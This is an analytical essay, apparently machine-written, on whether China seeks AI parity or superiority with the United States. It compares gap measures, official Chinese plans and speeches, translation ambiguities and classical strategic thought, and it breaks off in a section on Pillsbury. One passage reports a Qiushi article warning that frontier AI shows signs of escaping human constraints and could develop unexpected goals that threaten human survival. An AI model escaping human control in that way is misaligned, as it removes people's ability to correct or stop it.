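# Chinese Strategic Thought and Official Statements on AI Parity with the United States

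## What AI parity means and how a declared aim can differ from a strategy

The United States and China are the two leading countries in artificial intelligence, and the United States is ahead on most measures of the technology itself. Chinese officials say that their country wants to catch up and that no single country should dominate the field. Analysts abroad disagree about the goal behind these statements. Some think it is equality, some think equality is a stage on the way to a Chinese lead, and others doubt that Beijing cares very much about matching the best American systems.

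The dispute is hard to settle while China is behind. A government that wants to draw level and one that wants to overtake would take the same next step, and both could truthfully say that they must catch up, that they must make their own chips, and that nobody should have a monopoly. Their actions would differ only once they reached equality, and China has not reached it in the strongest models, which get most of the attention. Until it does, an outsider has to ask what exactly Chinese speakers want equality in, and how well their words match what the government funds and prepares.

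### Five kinds of parity

"AI parity" means rough equality between two countries in AI. It can refer to the quality of their best models, computing power, use of AI across the economy and the state, military systems, or influence over the rules for AI. A country can reach parity in one of these areas without reaching it in the others.

Most headlines concern frontier models, the few most capable systems at a given time. The United States still leads in this group by a margin of months.

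China's weakest position is probably in compute, the computing power needed to train and run models. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, and in *Inside China's mind on AI*, the journalist VandeHei (2026) rates the chips of the American company Nvidia far above those of any Chinese firm, including Huawei. "Money has never been the problem for us," Liang Wenfeng, the head of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, told an interviewer in 2024. He said the problem was the ban on chips. But data centres also need electricity, and there China has the advantage. BloombergNEF, an energy research firm that VandeHei cites, expects China to add almost six times as much generating capacity as the United States over the next five years.

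AI use is harder to compare. *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares three surveys that contradict one another. One from 2024 found that 83 percent of Chinese organisations used generative AI, against 65 percent of American ones. Microsoft estimated in November 2025 that 26.3 percent of working-age Americans used AI, against 15.4 percent of working-age Chinese. A McKinsey survey found 56 percent in Greater China and 57 percent in North America. The surveys conflict partly because they count different things, since a firm may have bought an AI tool that few of its employees use. Physical counts are more reliable. China had 2,027,200 factory robots at work in 2024 and the United States had 393,700, while three American companies hold more than half of the world's cloud computing market.

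On McKinsey's figures, China is level with the United States in AI use but well behind it in chips. Whether an official's claim of parity is correct therefore depends on which of the two the official means.

Military parity is the hardest to observe, because armed forces do not publish test results for their weapons. Parity in rule-making means that Chinese officials help write technical standards and international agreements rather than receive them finished. This depends more on standing than on capability, so a country could have an equal voice even if its models were a year out of date.

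### Half a year or 3 percent

In September 2026 VandeHei reported a consensus among the experts he and his colleagues talk to that Chinese models trail the best American ones by about half a year. He added that there is "no rock-solid way to measure it". Two weeks later *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published in the state-owned China Daily, reported a performance gap of around 3 percent, the lowest on record. The figure came from Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of an American company, which had put the gap at 15 percent earlier in the year and 9 percent in May.

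A gap of 3 percent and a lag of half a year measure different things. The gap is how much better the leader's model scores than the follower's on some set of tests on the same day. The lag is how long ago the leader did as well as the follower does now. To convert one to the other, you need to know how fast the leader is improving.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, publishes an index that combines many tests. The top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and one of the leading American models of December 2025 scored about 152. Three percent of that is between four and five points, or roughly four months of progress at the usual rate. If the leaders progressed twice as fast, the same 3 percent would amount to two months. The percentage also depends on the index's zero point, which is a convention. Moving it would change every percentage but not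 the lag in time.

The measured gap also depends on the choice of tests. In April 2026 Stanford University's AI Index put the gap between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). Bloomberg's figure a month later was more than three times as large. Tests that models have nearly mastered can make the differences between them look small. Two models that score 96 and 99 percent are three points apart, but the weaker one makes four times as many mistakes.

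Lags in time are also hard to measure, because companies release models in jumps. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, lists three ways to handle this. Suppose that the best American model scored 140 in January, a new one scored 150 in July, and a Chinese model arrives in December with 145. Comparing it with the July model, the next one above it, puts China five months behind, which understates the lag. Comparing it with the January model, the next one below, gives eleven months, which overstates it. scaling01 prefers the third method, a smooth line through the American scores, which reaches 145 in April and gives a lag of eight months.

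Epoch AI finds that every model at the top of its index since 2023 has come from the United States, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind. As an American agency, CAISI has some interest in an American lead, but its result is close to Epoch's average.

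Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, give a more recent measure of the gap, because Chinese companies make the strongest of them. CAISI (2026) judged that GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai, was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out, though still behind the American frontier. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, then beat it in CAISI's tests of hacking ability. Epoch AI puts the best open-weight models since January 2026 four months and 8 points behind the frontier. At 14 points a year, 8 points would be nearly seven months. It is plausible either that the leading models improved faster in 2026 or that the jumps between releases are distorting one of the figures.

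In late 2026, the best Chinese models are probably between a few months and eight months behind the best released American ones. The gap has narrowed considerably, since DW, the German broadcaster, says China was once up to five years behind. Besides its headline figure, the article in China Daily includes an estimate of the lag from Zhang Yaqin, a dean at Tsinghua University in Beijing. He puts it at two to three months, which is at the low end of the estimates.

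### Declared policy and action policy

The standard terms for the difference between a government's stated policy and its actual policy come from an argument about nuclear weapons. In January 1954 John Foster Dulles, President Eisenhower's secretary of state, announced that the United States would answer communist aggression at a time and place of its own choosing, with any weapon it had. This doctrine became known as massive retaliation. Paul Nitze, who had run the State Department's planning staff until the previous June, heard the speech in person and did not find the threat believable. According to the biography *America's Cold Warrior*, he objected that North Korea had attacked the South in 1950 even though the United States then had a practical monopoly on deliverable atomic bombs.

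Two years later, in *Foreign Affairs*, Nitze distinguished two senses of the word "policy". Declaratory policy consists of the statements a government makes for their political and psychological effect. Action policy consists of the guidelines that will actually govern its actions. The same distinction applies to AI. A declared aim is what a government publicly says it wants, while its strategy is the set of goals and priorities that guide its decisions, whether or not it states them.

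The Norwegian historian Njolstad (1994), in *In Search of Superiority*, divides a government's actions into three parts that an outsider can look for: what it plans to acquire, how it plans to use what it has, and what it deploys and where. He concludes that declarations "should never be analyzed in isolation". This is sound advice for reading China, though some declarations bind more than others. Arms Control Wonk (2009), a blog on nuclear policy, argued that an American promise never to use nuclear weapons first belonged in an executive order, because military planners would then have to work from it and other countries could rely on more than a reputation. By the same logic, a Chinese plan that gives ministries targets and deadlines is better evidence of strategy than a speech to a foreign audience.

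A government's declared aim can differ from its actual policy for at least four reasons, only one of which is deception. A government trying to overtake its rival might say it wants parity because admitting its real aim would bring tighter export controls or push the rival to move faster.

For diplomatic reasons, a government's declared aim can differ from its strategy without the government lying. NSC-30, a secret American memorandum of 1948, told the armed forces to plan for atomic war but advised against announcing in advance whether the president would order it. Truman never specified the circumstances in which he would. Vague language about "catching up" could similarly help Beijing by leaving all its later options open.

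Statements to domestic audiences may also be meant to motivate them. In June 2024 Xi Jinping told Chinese scientists that they were fighting on "the front line and main battlefield of international competition". *Winning the Defining Contest* (Williams, 2025) takes the phrase as a guide to what Xi wants, and it may be one. But a leader who needs researchers to work harder has reason to talk about battle whatever he plans to do with the results, and he may sound much milder in front of foreign diplomats.

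The remaining reason a declared aim can differ from a strategy is that officials disagree or policy changes over time. Njolstad describes two schools in Washington during the Cold War. One held that only a clear American lead in nuclear arms would deter the Soviet Union, while the other held that both sides were safest when equally vulnerable. The superiority school set policy in the 1950s and early 1960s, the parity school prevailed for about a decade after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and then the superiority school returned. A Soviet analyst who relied on sincere American statements in favour of parity in 1970 could have misjudged what American policy would be in 1981. Even the later administrations, by Njolstad's account, did not seriously expect to deny the Soviet Union equality in its main nuclear forces, and looked for an edge in command systems, stealth aircraft and cruise missiles.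 A state can accept equality in one area while it pursues superiority in a related one, which is a further reason to ask what a declared aim of parity covers.

### Who speaks for China

A quotation from "China" may come from the head of the Communist Party or from a company's marketing department. In rough order of authority, the speakers are these:

1. The Party leadership: Xi as general secretary, the Politburo and its Standing Committee, and the formal decisions of the Central Committee. Everyone else takes their line from here.
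2. The State Council, China's cabinet, which turns the line into plans. It issued the 2017 national AI plan, which treats drawing level as an early stage, and the AI+ programme of August 2025 for spreading AI through the economy, society and government.
3. The ministries. Each has its own audience, so the foreign ministry and the industry ministry can sound different without disagreeing.
4. The Party press. A commentary in the *People's Daily*, the Party's own newspaper, indicates the official line. A business story in China Daily, which addresses foreigners in English, may only relay someone else's number.
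5. Scholars. Some advise the government, but none can commit it.
6. Companies, which speak to customers and investors as well as to officials.

How much a statement counts depends on the speaker, whatever the outlet. Zhang's figure of two to three months appeared in a state newspaper but is still one academic's estimate. Similarly, the remark in the same article that Chinese models are "broadly comparable" with foreign rivals in basic capabilities comes from Yu Xiaohui, the former president of a research academy.

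Authoritative statements are also not necessarily candid. We can learn more about China's position in compute from Liang's complaint about chips than from most official speeches, even though it came from the bottom of the list. Much Chinese policy is also developed far below the people who announce it. Local governments supplied two-thirds of the country's science and technology funding in 2022, according to Williams, and local officials advance their careers by aligning with Xi's priorities. Even Moutai, a state-owned distiller, has set up funds to invest in semiconductors and biotechnology. A mayor or chief executive who repeats a slogan about leading the world may be seeking promotion.

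### Three readings

Analysts have interpreted China's strategy in this material in three ways. The superiority reading, which Williams shares, is that China treats parity as a stage on the way to overtaking the United States. The equal-standing reading is that China wants security and equal status, and would stop at rough parity. The application-first reading, which CSIS and VandeHei both outline, is that China cares more about using AI throughout its economy and state than about matching the best American models. These readings differ on what China would do once it was only a few months behind. It would catch up and then try to pull ahead if it wanted superiority, but would ease off after catching up if it wanted only equal standing. If application came first, Beijing might accept staying a few months behind for years, provided that its own models were good enough for its factories and offices.

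## What Chinese leaders and official documents say about catching up in AI

In July 2017 the State Council issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which runs to 2030 and sets 2020 as the date for catching up with the leading countries. Later texts are vaguer, calling for China to hold the "initiative" and gain an "advantage" without specifying whether it aims to get ahead, or by how much.

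### Drawing level by 2020

The State Council's (国务院) *新一代人工智能发展规划* (2017) called for China's AI technology and applications to be "in step with globally advanced levels" (与世界先进水平同步) by 2020, as translated in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). This is a plain statement of parity, though with the advanced countries as a group, and the plan sets out two further steps after it.

| Year | AI technology and applications | Core AI industry | Related industries |
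| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | in step with the world's advanced level (与世界先进水平同步) | over 150 billion yuan | over 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | some at a world-leading level (部分技术与应用达到世界领先水平) | over 400 billion yuan | over 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | world-leading overall (总体达到世界领先水平) | over 1 trillion yuan | over 10 trillion yuan |

The State Council acknowledged in its plan that China was behind. China ranked second in the world in AI papers and patents, but it had no major original results and trailed developed countries in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips. The plan allowed three years to close those gaps.

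The 2030 target may not go as far past parity as the English translation suggests. DigiChina translates it as becoming "the world's primary AI innovation center" (世界主要人工智能创新中心), but 主要 can mean either "main" or "major", and Chinese has no articles to distinguish "the main centre" from "a major centre". Near the start of the plan, 世界主要 also describes developed countries, and DigiChina translates that phrase as "the world's major developed countries". The target could therefore be to become a major world centre, which China could achieve without displacing the United States. "World-leading level" is similarly ambiguous, since several countries can be at the same level.

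The plan's opening paragraph calls for a "first-mover advantage" (先发优势), which two countries cannot both have. The plan also says China should hold the "commanding heights" (制高点) of AI technology by 2030. However these phrases are translated, the plan aims beyond parity, but it doesn't specify the size of the lead or mention the United States by name.

The plan's three steps set numerical targets only for the size of industries. The plan gives no measure of "world-leading", so no ministry could clearly fail to achieve it. *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017) gives another reason for caution. Rogier Creemers, one of the plan's translators, compared it to a list for Santa, with some passages included only to soothe a quarrelsome bureaucracy. He thought it was a mistake to see the plan as merely a ploy for world domination, because it was so concerned with health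 costs, city traffic and an ageing population. Paul Triolo and Graham Webster traced the plan to the Ministry of Science and Technology, which was losing influence and had reason to tie itself to a fashionable field. Elsa Kania, the fourth translator, took the ambition more literally and thought China might surpass the United States.

These views are compatible, because a ministry in decline will make big promises that it expects its superiors to like. The targets are decent evidence that leaders in Beijing welcomed the goal of world leadership in 2017, but weaker evidence that anyone had worked out how to reach it.

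### Two Politburo sessions

The Politburo, the Party's top two dozen or so officials, holds a study session every month or two where an outside expert lectures and then Xi speaks. The state news agency Xinhua publishes a summary of each. Two of these sessions have dealt with AI, and their summaries are the most authoritative record of what Xi has told senior officials about it.

At the first, on 31 October 2018, Xi called AI a "strategic handhold" for gaining the initiative in global competition in science and technology, according to DigiChina's *Translation* (2018). He wanted China in the "front ranks" of AI theory and on the "high ground" in core technologies, which had to be "firmly grasped in our own hands". He also spoke of a "lead goose" (头雁) effect, in which AI, not China, leads and pulls other technologies along behind it. Much of the rest concerned factories, hospitals, care for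 the elderly and city government. Xi gave no date for catching up and did not compare China with any particular country.

Xi was blunter about science as a whole in a 2018 speech, *Strive to Become the World's Primary Center for Science*, which set out reforms meant to make China the leading centre of research and innovation. The Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, didn't publish it until around the time of the 14th Five-Year Plan in 2021. The speech suggests what Xi wants for Chinese science in the long run, but it sets no target for AI.

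The second session, on 25 April 2025, followed DeepSeek's success that winter. Xi told the Politburo that China's overall strength in AI had leapt forward but that "shortcomings and weaknesses" (短板弱项) remained in basic theory and core technologies. He said officials should "face up to the gaps" (正视差距) and redouble their efforts. He then said what China needed to do to 占领先机、赢得优势 (roughly, "seize the initiative and win the advantage"). The two main English versions translate this passage differently.

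CSIS's *习近平在中共中央政治局第二十次集体学习时强调 坚持自立自强 突出应用导向 推动人工智能健康有序发展* (2025), which prints the Chinese and English side by side, translates a phrase in the summary of the Politburo study session as "take the lead and gain an advantage". Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), a translation of the same summary by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), has "seize this critical moment" and "win superiority". CSET writes in its introduction that Xi stressed the importance of "achieving superiority in AI".

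"Superiority" is probably too strong a translation of 优势. The same word occurs in the summary's opening paragraph, where Xi urges officials to use the strengths of China's system for concentrating national resources, and CSET's translators call those "advantages". CSIS's "take the lead" is also stronger than 占领先机, which means getting in early on an opportunity. A plain translation of the whole phrase would be "seize the early opportunity and win an advantage". That still isn't parity, because an advantage is something one side has over another. But an advantage can be partial, for instance in cost or factory robots, while "superiority" suggests being ahead overall.

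Specialists in DigiChina's *Forum* on the session disagreed about Xi's aims. Triolo called it "game on for AI supremacy" but described a defensive motive. He said the leadership saw falling behind as an existential threat and feared that Washington would use a lead in artificial general intelligence (AGI) against China. Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, thought Beijing saw a competition it could win by putting AI to use. Helen Toner of CSET was struck that the summary did not mention large language models, reasoning models, AGI or superintelligence. The expert lecturer, Zheng Nanning, was a computer vision specialist from an earlier generation of the field.

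Toner's observation suggests that China's leadership is not fixed on matching the best American models. She points out that published summaries are selective, so the Politburo may have discussed such models in private. But when Xi named particular technologies to master, he chose chips and basic software, which any use of AI depends on.

### AI+ and the Five-Year Plan

Four months later the State Council published its opinions on the AI+ programme, which contain the most precise AI targets since 2017. None of them concerns China's rank among countries. The best known is that the adoption rate of new-generation smart devices, AI agents and similar applications should exceed 90 percent by 2030. This figure is easily mistaken for the share of the economy that will run on AI.

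The State Council's target (国务院, 2025) is an adoption rate above 90 percent for new-generation smart devices, AI agents "and the like" (新一代智能终端、智能体等应用普及率超90%). In CSET's English translation, the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025) lists connected cars, AI-equipped phones and computers, robots, home appliances and wearables among the devices. Someone who replaced an old phone with a new one could therefore count towards the 90 percent without ever using a frontier model. The target paragraph also doesn't specify whether the percentage is of people, households or firms. The target for 2027 is 70 percent. CSET translates the same Chinese term as "penetration rate" in the 2027 target and "adoption rate" in the later one.

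By 2027 China is to "take the lead" (率先) in integrating AI with six fields, including science, industry and public services. 率先 means doing something first, and here it most naturally means that China will integrate AI with these six fields before other fields, not that it will do so before the United States.

The document calls for new model architectures, more efficient training, better AI chips and very large computing clusters, but it lists these under "basic support capabilities", after its long list of uses for AI. The State Council's 2017 plan aimed for world leadership in AI by 2030, whereas its 2025 target for that year was for AI to become a major source of economic growth.

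The 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, restored some of the competitive language. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, writing in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), counted 52 mentions of AI, compared with six in the 2021 plan. He quotes the plan's calls to win the "strategic initiative" amid "fierce international competition" and to "storm heavily fortified positions". Its language is still milder than that of the American AI plan, which aims at "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance".

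On AI, the Five-Year Plan draws on China's strengths in data, industry and settings for applying the technology, and promises to "deepen and expand" AI+ (深化拓展"人工智能+"). The scholar Yang Jianlei opened an essay with that passage in *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026), a symposium for Party readers in *Red Flag Manuscripts* (红旗文稿). Yang went further than the plan, writing that China had long been good at "follower-style innovation" (跟随式创新) and was often stuck in the awkward position of the chaser. He wrote that it now had to work out how to move from "following" (跟随) to "leading" (引领).

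Yang's essay is one scholar's opinion, but it gives a fair idea of what an author can respectably publish in China. He also expected the lead to come from a different route. He wanted China to stop depending on the Western method of using ever more computing power and electricity, and to let the needs of its factories shape new models and chips.

### What foreign audiences hear

Chinese officials rarely speak of catching up when they address foreigners. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Xi made four proposals, for openness, safety, respect between civilisations and better global governance. *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026), an English-language article in the state-run *Global Times*, reported that he wanted "human wisdom and international consensus" to guide the technology. Chinese commentators have most insistently quoted the line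 that AI must always remain under human control (确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下).

Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who heads the Party's commission on science and technology, came closest to rejecting the idea of a race. He said in early 2025 that China would not "blindly follow trends or engage in unrestrained international competition". ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, included the remark in a staged debate between a Skeptic, who doubts that China is racing for AGI, and a Believer, who is sure of it. The Skeptic took Ding at his word, but the Believer answered that he was being diplomatic to avoid alarming American policymakers.

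Even if Ding was sincere, his words don't settle whether China hopes to win the AI competition. He was describing how China would compete, and a country can show restraint in a competition it hopes to win. His statement also didn't commit China to any limit that a foreign government could check.

In the latest exchange with Washington, Xi met Donald Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Trump announced the next day that they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, and his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, reported an understanding on military decisions. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) notes that China's own record of the meeting is short and adds hardly any detail. China could agree to guardrails whether it wanted to lead in AI, draw level or do neither.

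### Is parity anywhere the final goal?

None of these texts describes parity with the United States as China's final goal. Only the 2017 plan clearly describes reaching parity, which it set as the target for 2020. The "advantage" Xi spoke of in 2025 goes beyond parity, and the AI+ targets do not concern China's rank.

The term "initiative" appears throughout nearly the whole record. In 2017 the State Council wanted the "strategic initiative" (战略主动) in a new stage of international competition. Xi used the idea in 2018, and again in 2025 when he spoke of holding the initiative (主动权) in AI development and governance. The Five-Year Plan repeated it. Having the initiative means acting on one's own plans instead of reacting to someone else's. A country that buys its best chips from a rival lacks it, as China found when the United States restricted sales. If a country made its own chips and could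 set its own course, it might still have the initiative even with models some months behind.

The word "initiative" is therefore consistent with all three readings. On the superiority reading, only the leader truly has the initiative. On the equal-standing reading, having it means that nobody can dictate to China. On the application-first reading, it means having a secure supply of AI that is good enough for Chinese industry. Matthew Johnson argues from these texts that parity is a step towards superiority, and the phrases "commanding heights" and "first-mover advantage" support his argument better than "initiative" does.

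Chinese leaders tell domestic and foreign audiences different things, mostly by choosing different topics. Two Chinese words translate into English as "gap". Leaders talk about 差距, the distance between China and the countries ahead of it, when they address officials at home. When they address foreigners, they talk about 鸿沟, the gulf between countries that have AI and those that don't, which China offers to help close. Talking about 鸿沟 presents China as a friend of poorer countries and leaves out its own distance from the United States.

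The summary of the April 2025 Politburo session combines competitive and cooperative language. Xi told the Politburo to face China's weaknesses and, a few paragraphs later, called AI an "international public good". So the language of cooperation is used at home as well as abroad, and Chinese officials have to study it. The competitive language is also public. The State Council published the 2017 plan in full, and an English translation followed within two weeks. But foreigners who rely on China's own English-language media get less. DigiChina's editors noted that the official English coverage of the 2018 session had considerably less detail than the Chinese.

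Simple deception probably doesn't explain the milder statements, because a government hiding a plan to lead would hardly print "world-leading" in a public document with dates. Selective emphasis could still mislead a foreign official who knew only the speeches.

### AGI or general-purpose AI

In spring 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, the Politburo called for attention to developing 通用人工智能 and to an innovation ecosystem around it. Many English accounts translate the term as "artificial general intelligence", but 通用 also means "for general use". If the Politburo meant artificial general intelligence, China's leaders had endorsed the goal of the leading American laboratories, and parity in frontier models would matter a great deal to them. But the Politburo may have meant only AI that can do many tasks, like ChatGPT, rather than a single task, like face recognition.

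The strongest evidence for the modest meaning is an opinion article published in the *People's Daily* a couple of months later. According to ChinaTalk, the article referred directly to the meeting and contrasted the term with "specialised AI". It used the term for systems that handle many kinds of task, not machines that outthink people, and described even those systems as being at an early stage. Party media often clarify a new phrase this way after a big meeting, so the article carries more weight than an ordinary opinion piece.

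The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology later made 通用人工智能 a focus of a funding round. Projects were to build data centres with 1,024 graphics processors by 2025, at a time when American companies were planning clusters of 100,000. The ministry grouped the term with humanoid robots, brain-computer interfaces and the metaverse. Beijing, Anhui and Guangdong announced their own programmes. They expressed some interest in brain-inspired AI, but most of the detail concerned health care, government services and self-driving cars.

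ChinaTalk's Believer replied that everybody was talking about AGI that spring, so the Politburo could not have used the term innocently. That is a reasonable point about the mood of the time, but the 2017 plan had already listed mathematical models for 通用人工智能 among its research topics, five years before ChatGPT. The same plan also applies 通用 to chips (高端通用芯片), where it can only mean "general-purpose". It refers to human-level ability explicitly elsewhere, in a passage on combining people with machines to reach intelligence that would "approach or exceed" the human level (接近或超过人类智能水平).

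"General-purpose AI" is therefore the better translation for 2023. The case for it is weaker in the Five-Year Plan of 2026, which encourages the "exploration of development pathways" towards 通用人工智能. The drafters probably had a more capable kind of system in mind, which they did not define. Chinese companies had already been selling general-purpose models for years, so it would be odd to call for exploring pathways towards them. Johanna Costigan, a writer on Chinese technology, again prefers "general-purpose" for the plan in DigiChina's 2026 *Forum*.

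Whatever the Politburo meant by the term, it was in no hurry. Costigan points out that the government's work report of the same month, which sets priorities for a single year, does not use the term. Scholars and companies may pursue AGI, as DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng openly does, but the state has told them to treat it as one line of research among several. American observers who simply translate the term as "AGI" will overestimate the Politburo's commitment to the race to build it.

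### The "intelligence explosion" article

On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met Xi, *Qiushi* published online Qing Yuan's article on the challenges of global AI governance, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (青原, 2026). Qing Yuan wrote that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an intelligence explosion (智能爆发), AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect, and might even threaten human survival (威胁人类生存).

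According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, an American specialist on Chinese AI policy, called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. How strong it is depends partly on how readers understand the term 智能爆发. It is usually translated as "intelligence explosion", the idea that AI could improve itself faster and faster until it far surpassed humans. Some Chinese readers take it more loosely as a "burst" of intelligence, which could just mean rapid progress.

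The stronger sense fits the context better. Earlier in the article, Qing Yuan describes advanced agents that show signs of continuous self-evolution (持续自我进化), with abilities that ordinary tests cannot predict. Chinese companies were also discussing AI that improves itself. Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), which makes GLM-5.2, wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist had called self-improving AI "a very plain idea".

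It is less clear whose view the article expresses. *Qiushi* belongs to the Party's Central Committee, and its editors would not carelessly print a warning about human extinction in the week of a summit. The Party's newspapers had also covered the subject before. In February a *People's Daily* commentator interviewed Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, about the dangers of superintelligence, and China Daily published an English edition as *Superintelligence development* (2026), subtitled "Better slow than sorry".

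But the sentence may well be the journal's own and not an announcement of policy. Qing Yuan puts several passages from Xi's July speech in quotation marks, but the passage on human survival is not one of them. In the quoted passages, Xi speaks of "governance challenges" and safety. *Qiushi*'s website (求是网) republished the remedies eleven days later, in *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026), without the sentence. *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系*, a *People's Daily* commentary of 1 December by Zhang Hongshi (张洪石, 2026), starts from the same speech. Zhang, who runs a provincial academy of social sciences, lists systems going out of control (系统失控) as a risk to public safety but mentions neither an intelligence explosion nor human survival.

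The editors evidently thought the warning was acceptable to print, but no leader had yet repeated it. If Xi or a Central Committee document used the phrase, Sheehan's assessment would apply to the leadership as well as the journal.

Qing Yuan proposes conventional remedies: better tools for detecting risks, "red lines" for safety, help for developing countries and cooperation that starts with easy subjects such as disaster relief. Industry would keep reasonable room to experiment. The article blames "a few countries" for repeated export controls and for exclusive clubs that bypass the United Nations. It does not call for a slowdown or argue that being half a year behind has become far more dangerous. A government that feared an intelligence explosion might want every country to pause, or might equally worry that the leader could use those months to get too far ahead to catch.

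## Chinese strategic thought and whether it predicts policy

China's official texts do not show whether its leaders would stop at parity, so some analysts look for an answer in older Chinese writing about strategy. They assume that Chinese leaders share a strategic culture, a set of inherited beliefs about how to handle rivals and when to use force. If that is true, analysts who know the culture could predict what Beijing would do after catching up in AI.

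Analysts most often cite Sun Tzu's advice on deception and winning without battle, the concept of *shi*, Mao Zedong's theory of protracted war, Deng Xiaoping's phrase *taoguang yanghui*, and the slogan "catch up and surpass".

### Sun Tzu and shi

*The Art of War*, a book of thirteen short chapters traditionally credited to Sun Tzu (also spelled Sunzi), dates from the centuries before 221 BC, when rival Chinese kingdoms were fighting for survival. Its first chapter describes warfare as a way of deception (兵者，诡道也) and gives examples of a general's tricks, such as making an army look unable to attack when it is able, or far away when it is close. Raphals (2016), in *Sunzi versus Xunzi*, finds that deception is central to the book's approach to war and often takes the form of indirect action.

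In the third chapter of *The Art of War*, Sun Tzu ranks four ways of defeating an enemy. The best is to ruin his plans, and the next best is to break up his alliances. Fighting his army comes third and besieging his cities last, because a siege ties down a large force for a long time. He also writes there that subduing an enemy without fighting is better than winning a hundred battles.

In *Sunzi, the Military Classics, and the Chinese way of war by punishment*, Stevens (2026) thinks Western readers make too much of Sun Tzu's remark about avoiding battle. Most of Sun Tzu's book is about preparing for battles and fighting them cleverly. His reasons for avoiding battle are also practical, since a long campaign impoverishes the people and may tempt a third state to attack the exhausted winner. Stevens adds that the United States, too, would rather station an aircraft carrier off an enemy's coast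 than fight a long war. China's Academy of Military Sciences has counted 3,790 wars in the country's history.

Both passages are about methods. Sun Tzu tells a general how to beat an enemy the ruler has already decided to fight, and that advice would be as useful to a ruler who wanted equality as to one who wanted dominance.

The fifth chapter of Sun Tzu's *The Art of War* is about shi (势), the force an army gets from its position and timing, in addition to its soldiers and weapons. Sun Tzu compares it to a torrent fast enough to carry stones. In Stevens's account, a commander creates favorable conditions with indirect moves, then attacks directly once he has momentum. Stevens sees a modern example in China's pressure on Taiwan, where fishing fleets, naval drills and online persuasion wear down the island's resolve well before any war.

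The character 势 is common in modern Chinese. It is the second half of 优势, the "advantage" that Xi told the Politburo to win in AI. People also use 优势 for everyday advantages, such as a shop's lower prices, so the word doesn't show that a speaker is thinking of Sun Tzu.

### Mao, Deng and "catch up and surpass"

Mao set out his theory of protracted war in lectures in 1938, after Japan had taken Beijing, Shanghai and Nanjing. He argued that China would win, but slowly, disagreeing both with Chinese who thought their country was bound to lose and with those who expected a quick victory. He reasoned that Japan was stronger but too small to sustain a long war, while China was weak but large and would grow stronger as it mobilised. He predicted three stages: a Japanese offensive, a long stalemate, and a Chinese counter-offensive.

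In the last of Mao's three stages, China would drive the Japanese out, but Mao did not propose to conquer Japan. Anyone who applies the stages to AI has to decide what corresponds to Chinese territory. If it is the supply of chips to Chinese companies, the contest ends when China can make its own, but if it is the world market, China has to be ahead before the contest ends.

Deng's phrase, 韬光养晦 (*taoguang yanghui*), dates from the years after the Tiananmen crackdown of 1989, when China was isolated and communist governments in Europe were falling. Pentagon reports translated it as "hide our capabilities and bide our time", which became the usual English version. Literally it means something like "conceal one's light and cultivate obscurity", with no mention of capabilities or waiting for the right moment. Chinese officials prefer "keep a low profile". In 2010 Dai Bingguo, then the senior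 official for foreign affairs, complained that foreigners had misread the phrase as describing a plot, and said it meant that China should be modest and not take the lead or expand.

The two sides also disagree about what the phrase evokes. Those who suspect a plot think of Goujian, a fifth-century BC king who humbly served the ruler who had defeated him, rebuilt his strength over many years and then destroyed that ruler's kingdom. Others point to a sixth-century preface to the works of a reclusive poet, in which sages hide their light and worthy men withdraw from the world.

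Deng's own use of the phrase is better evidence than either story. According to his official chronology, he said in April 1992 that China would have to work in this way for some more years before it became a fairly large political force, and that its words would then carry different weight abroad. "Bide our time" is therefore a loose translation but a reasonable account of his thinking. Rush Doshi, an American scholar of Party texts, also ties the phrase to China's relative power. But Deng expected China to gain a stronger voice after the wait, which falls short of replacing the United States.

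"Catch up and surpass" (赶超) has foreign roots, since Soviet leaders were using the same slogan in the 1920s. In November 1957 Mao told communist leaders in Moscow that China would overtake Britain in steel in about 15 years. The Chinese slogan became 超英赶美, "surpass Britain, catch up with America", which called only for catching up with the United States. When writers combine the two verbs into 赶超, readers can't tell whether catching up would be enough.

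Mao launched the Great Leap Forward in 1958 to speed up China's growth, and the famine that followed killed tens of millions of people. A blog post, *Review of The Hundred Year Marathon* (2020), points out that Mao talked of overtaking Britain and America while China spent thirty years in poverty and political infighting. His ambition was probably sincere, but it would have been a poor predictor of China's position in 1975.

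### Pillsbury's hundred-year marathon

Michael Pillsbury, who worked in the Pentagon under Ronald Reagan and the elder George Bush and later advised Donald Trump, built the best-known theory on ideas like these. In *The Hundred-Year Marathon* (2015), he argues that China has a secret plan to replace the United States as the leading power by 2049, a century after the founding of the People's Republic. The Christian Science Monitor's *'The Hundred-Year Marathon' outlines a long-term Chinese strategy to replace the US* lists the plan's stages as acquiring Western technology, building a powerful economy and then taking America's place, perhaps without fighting.

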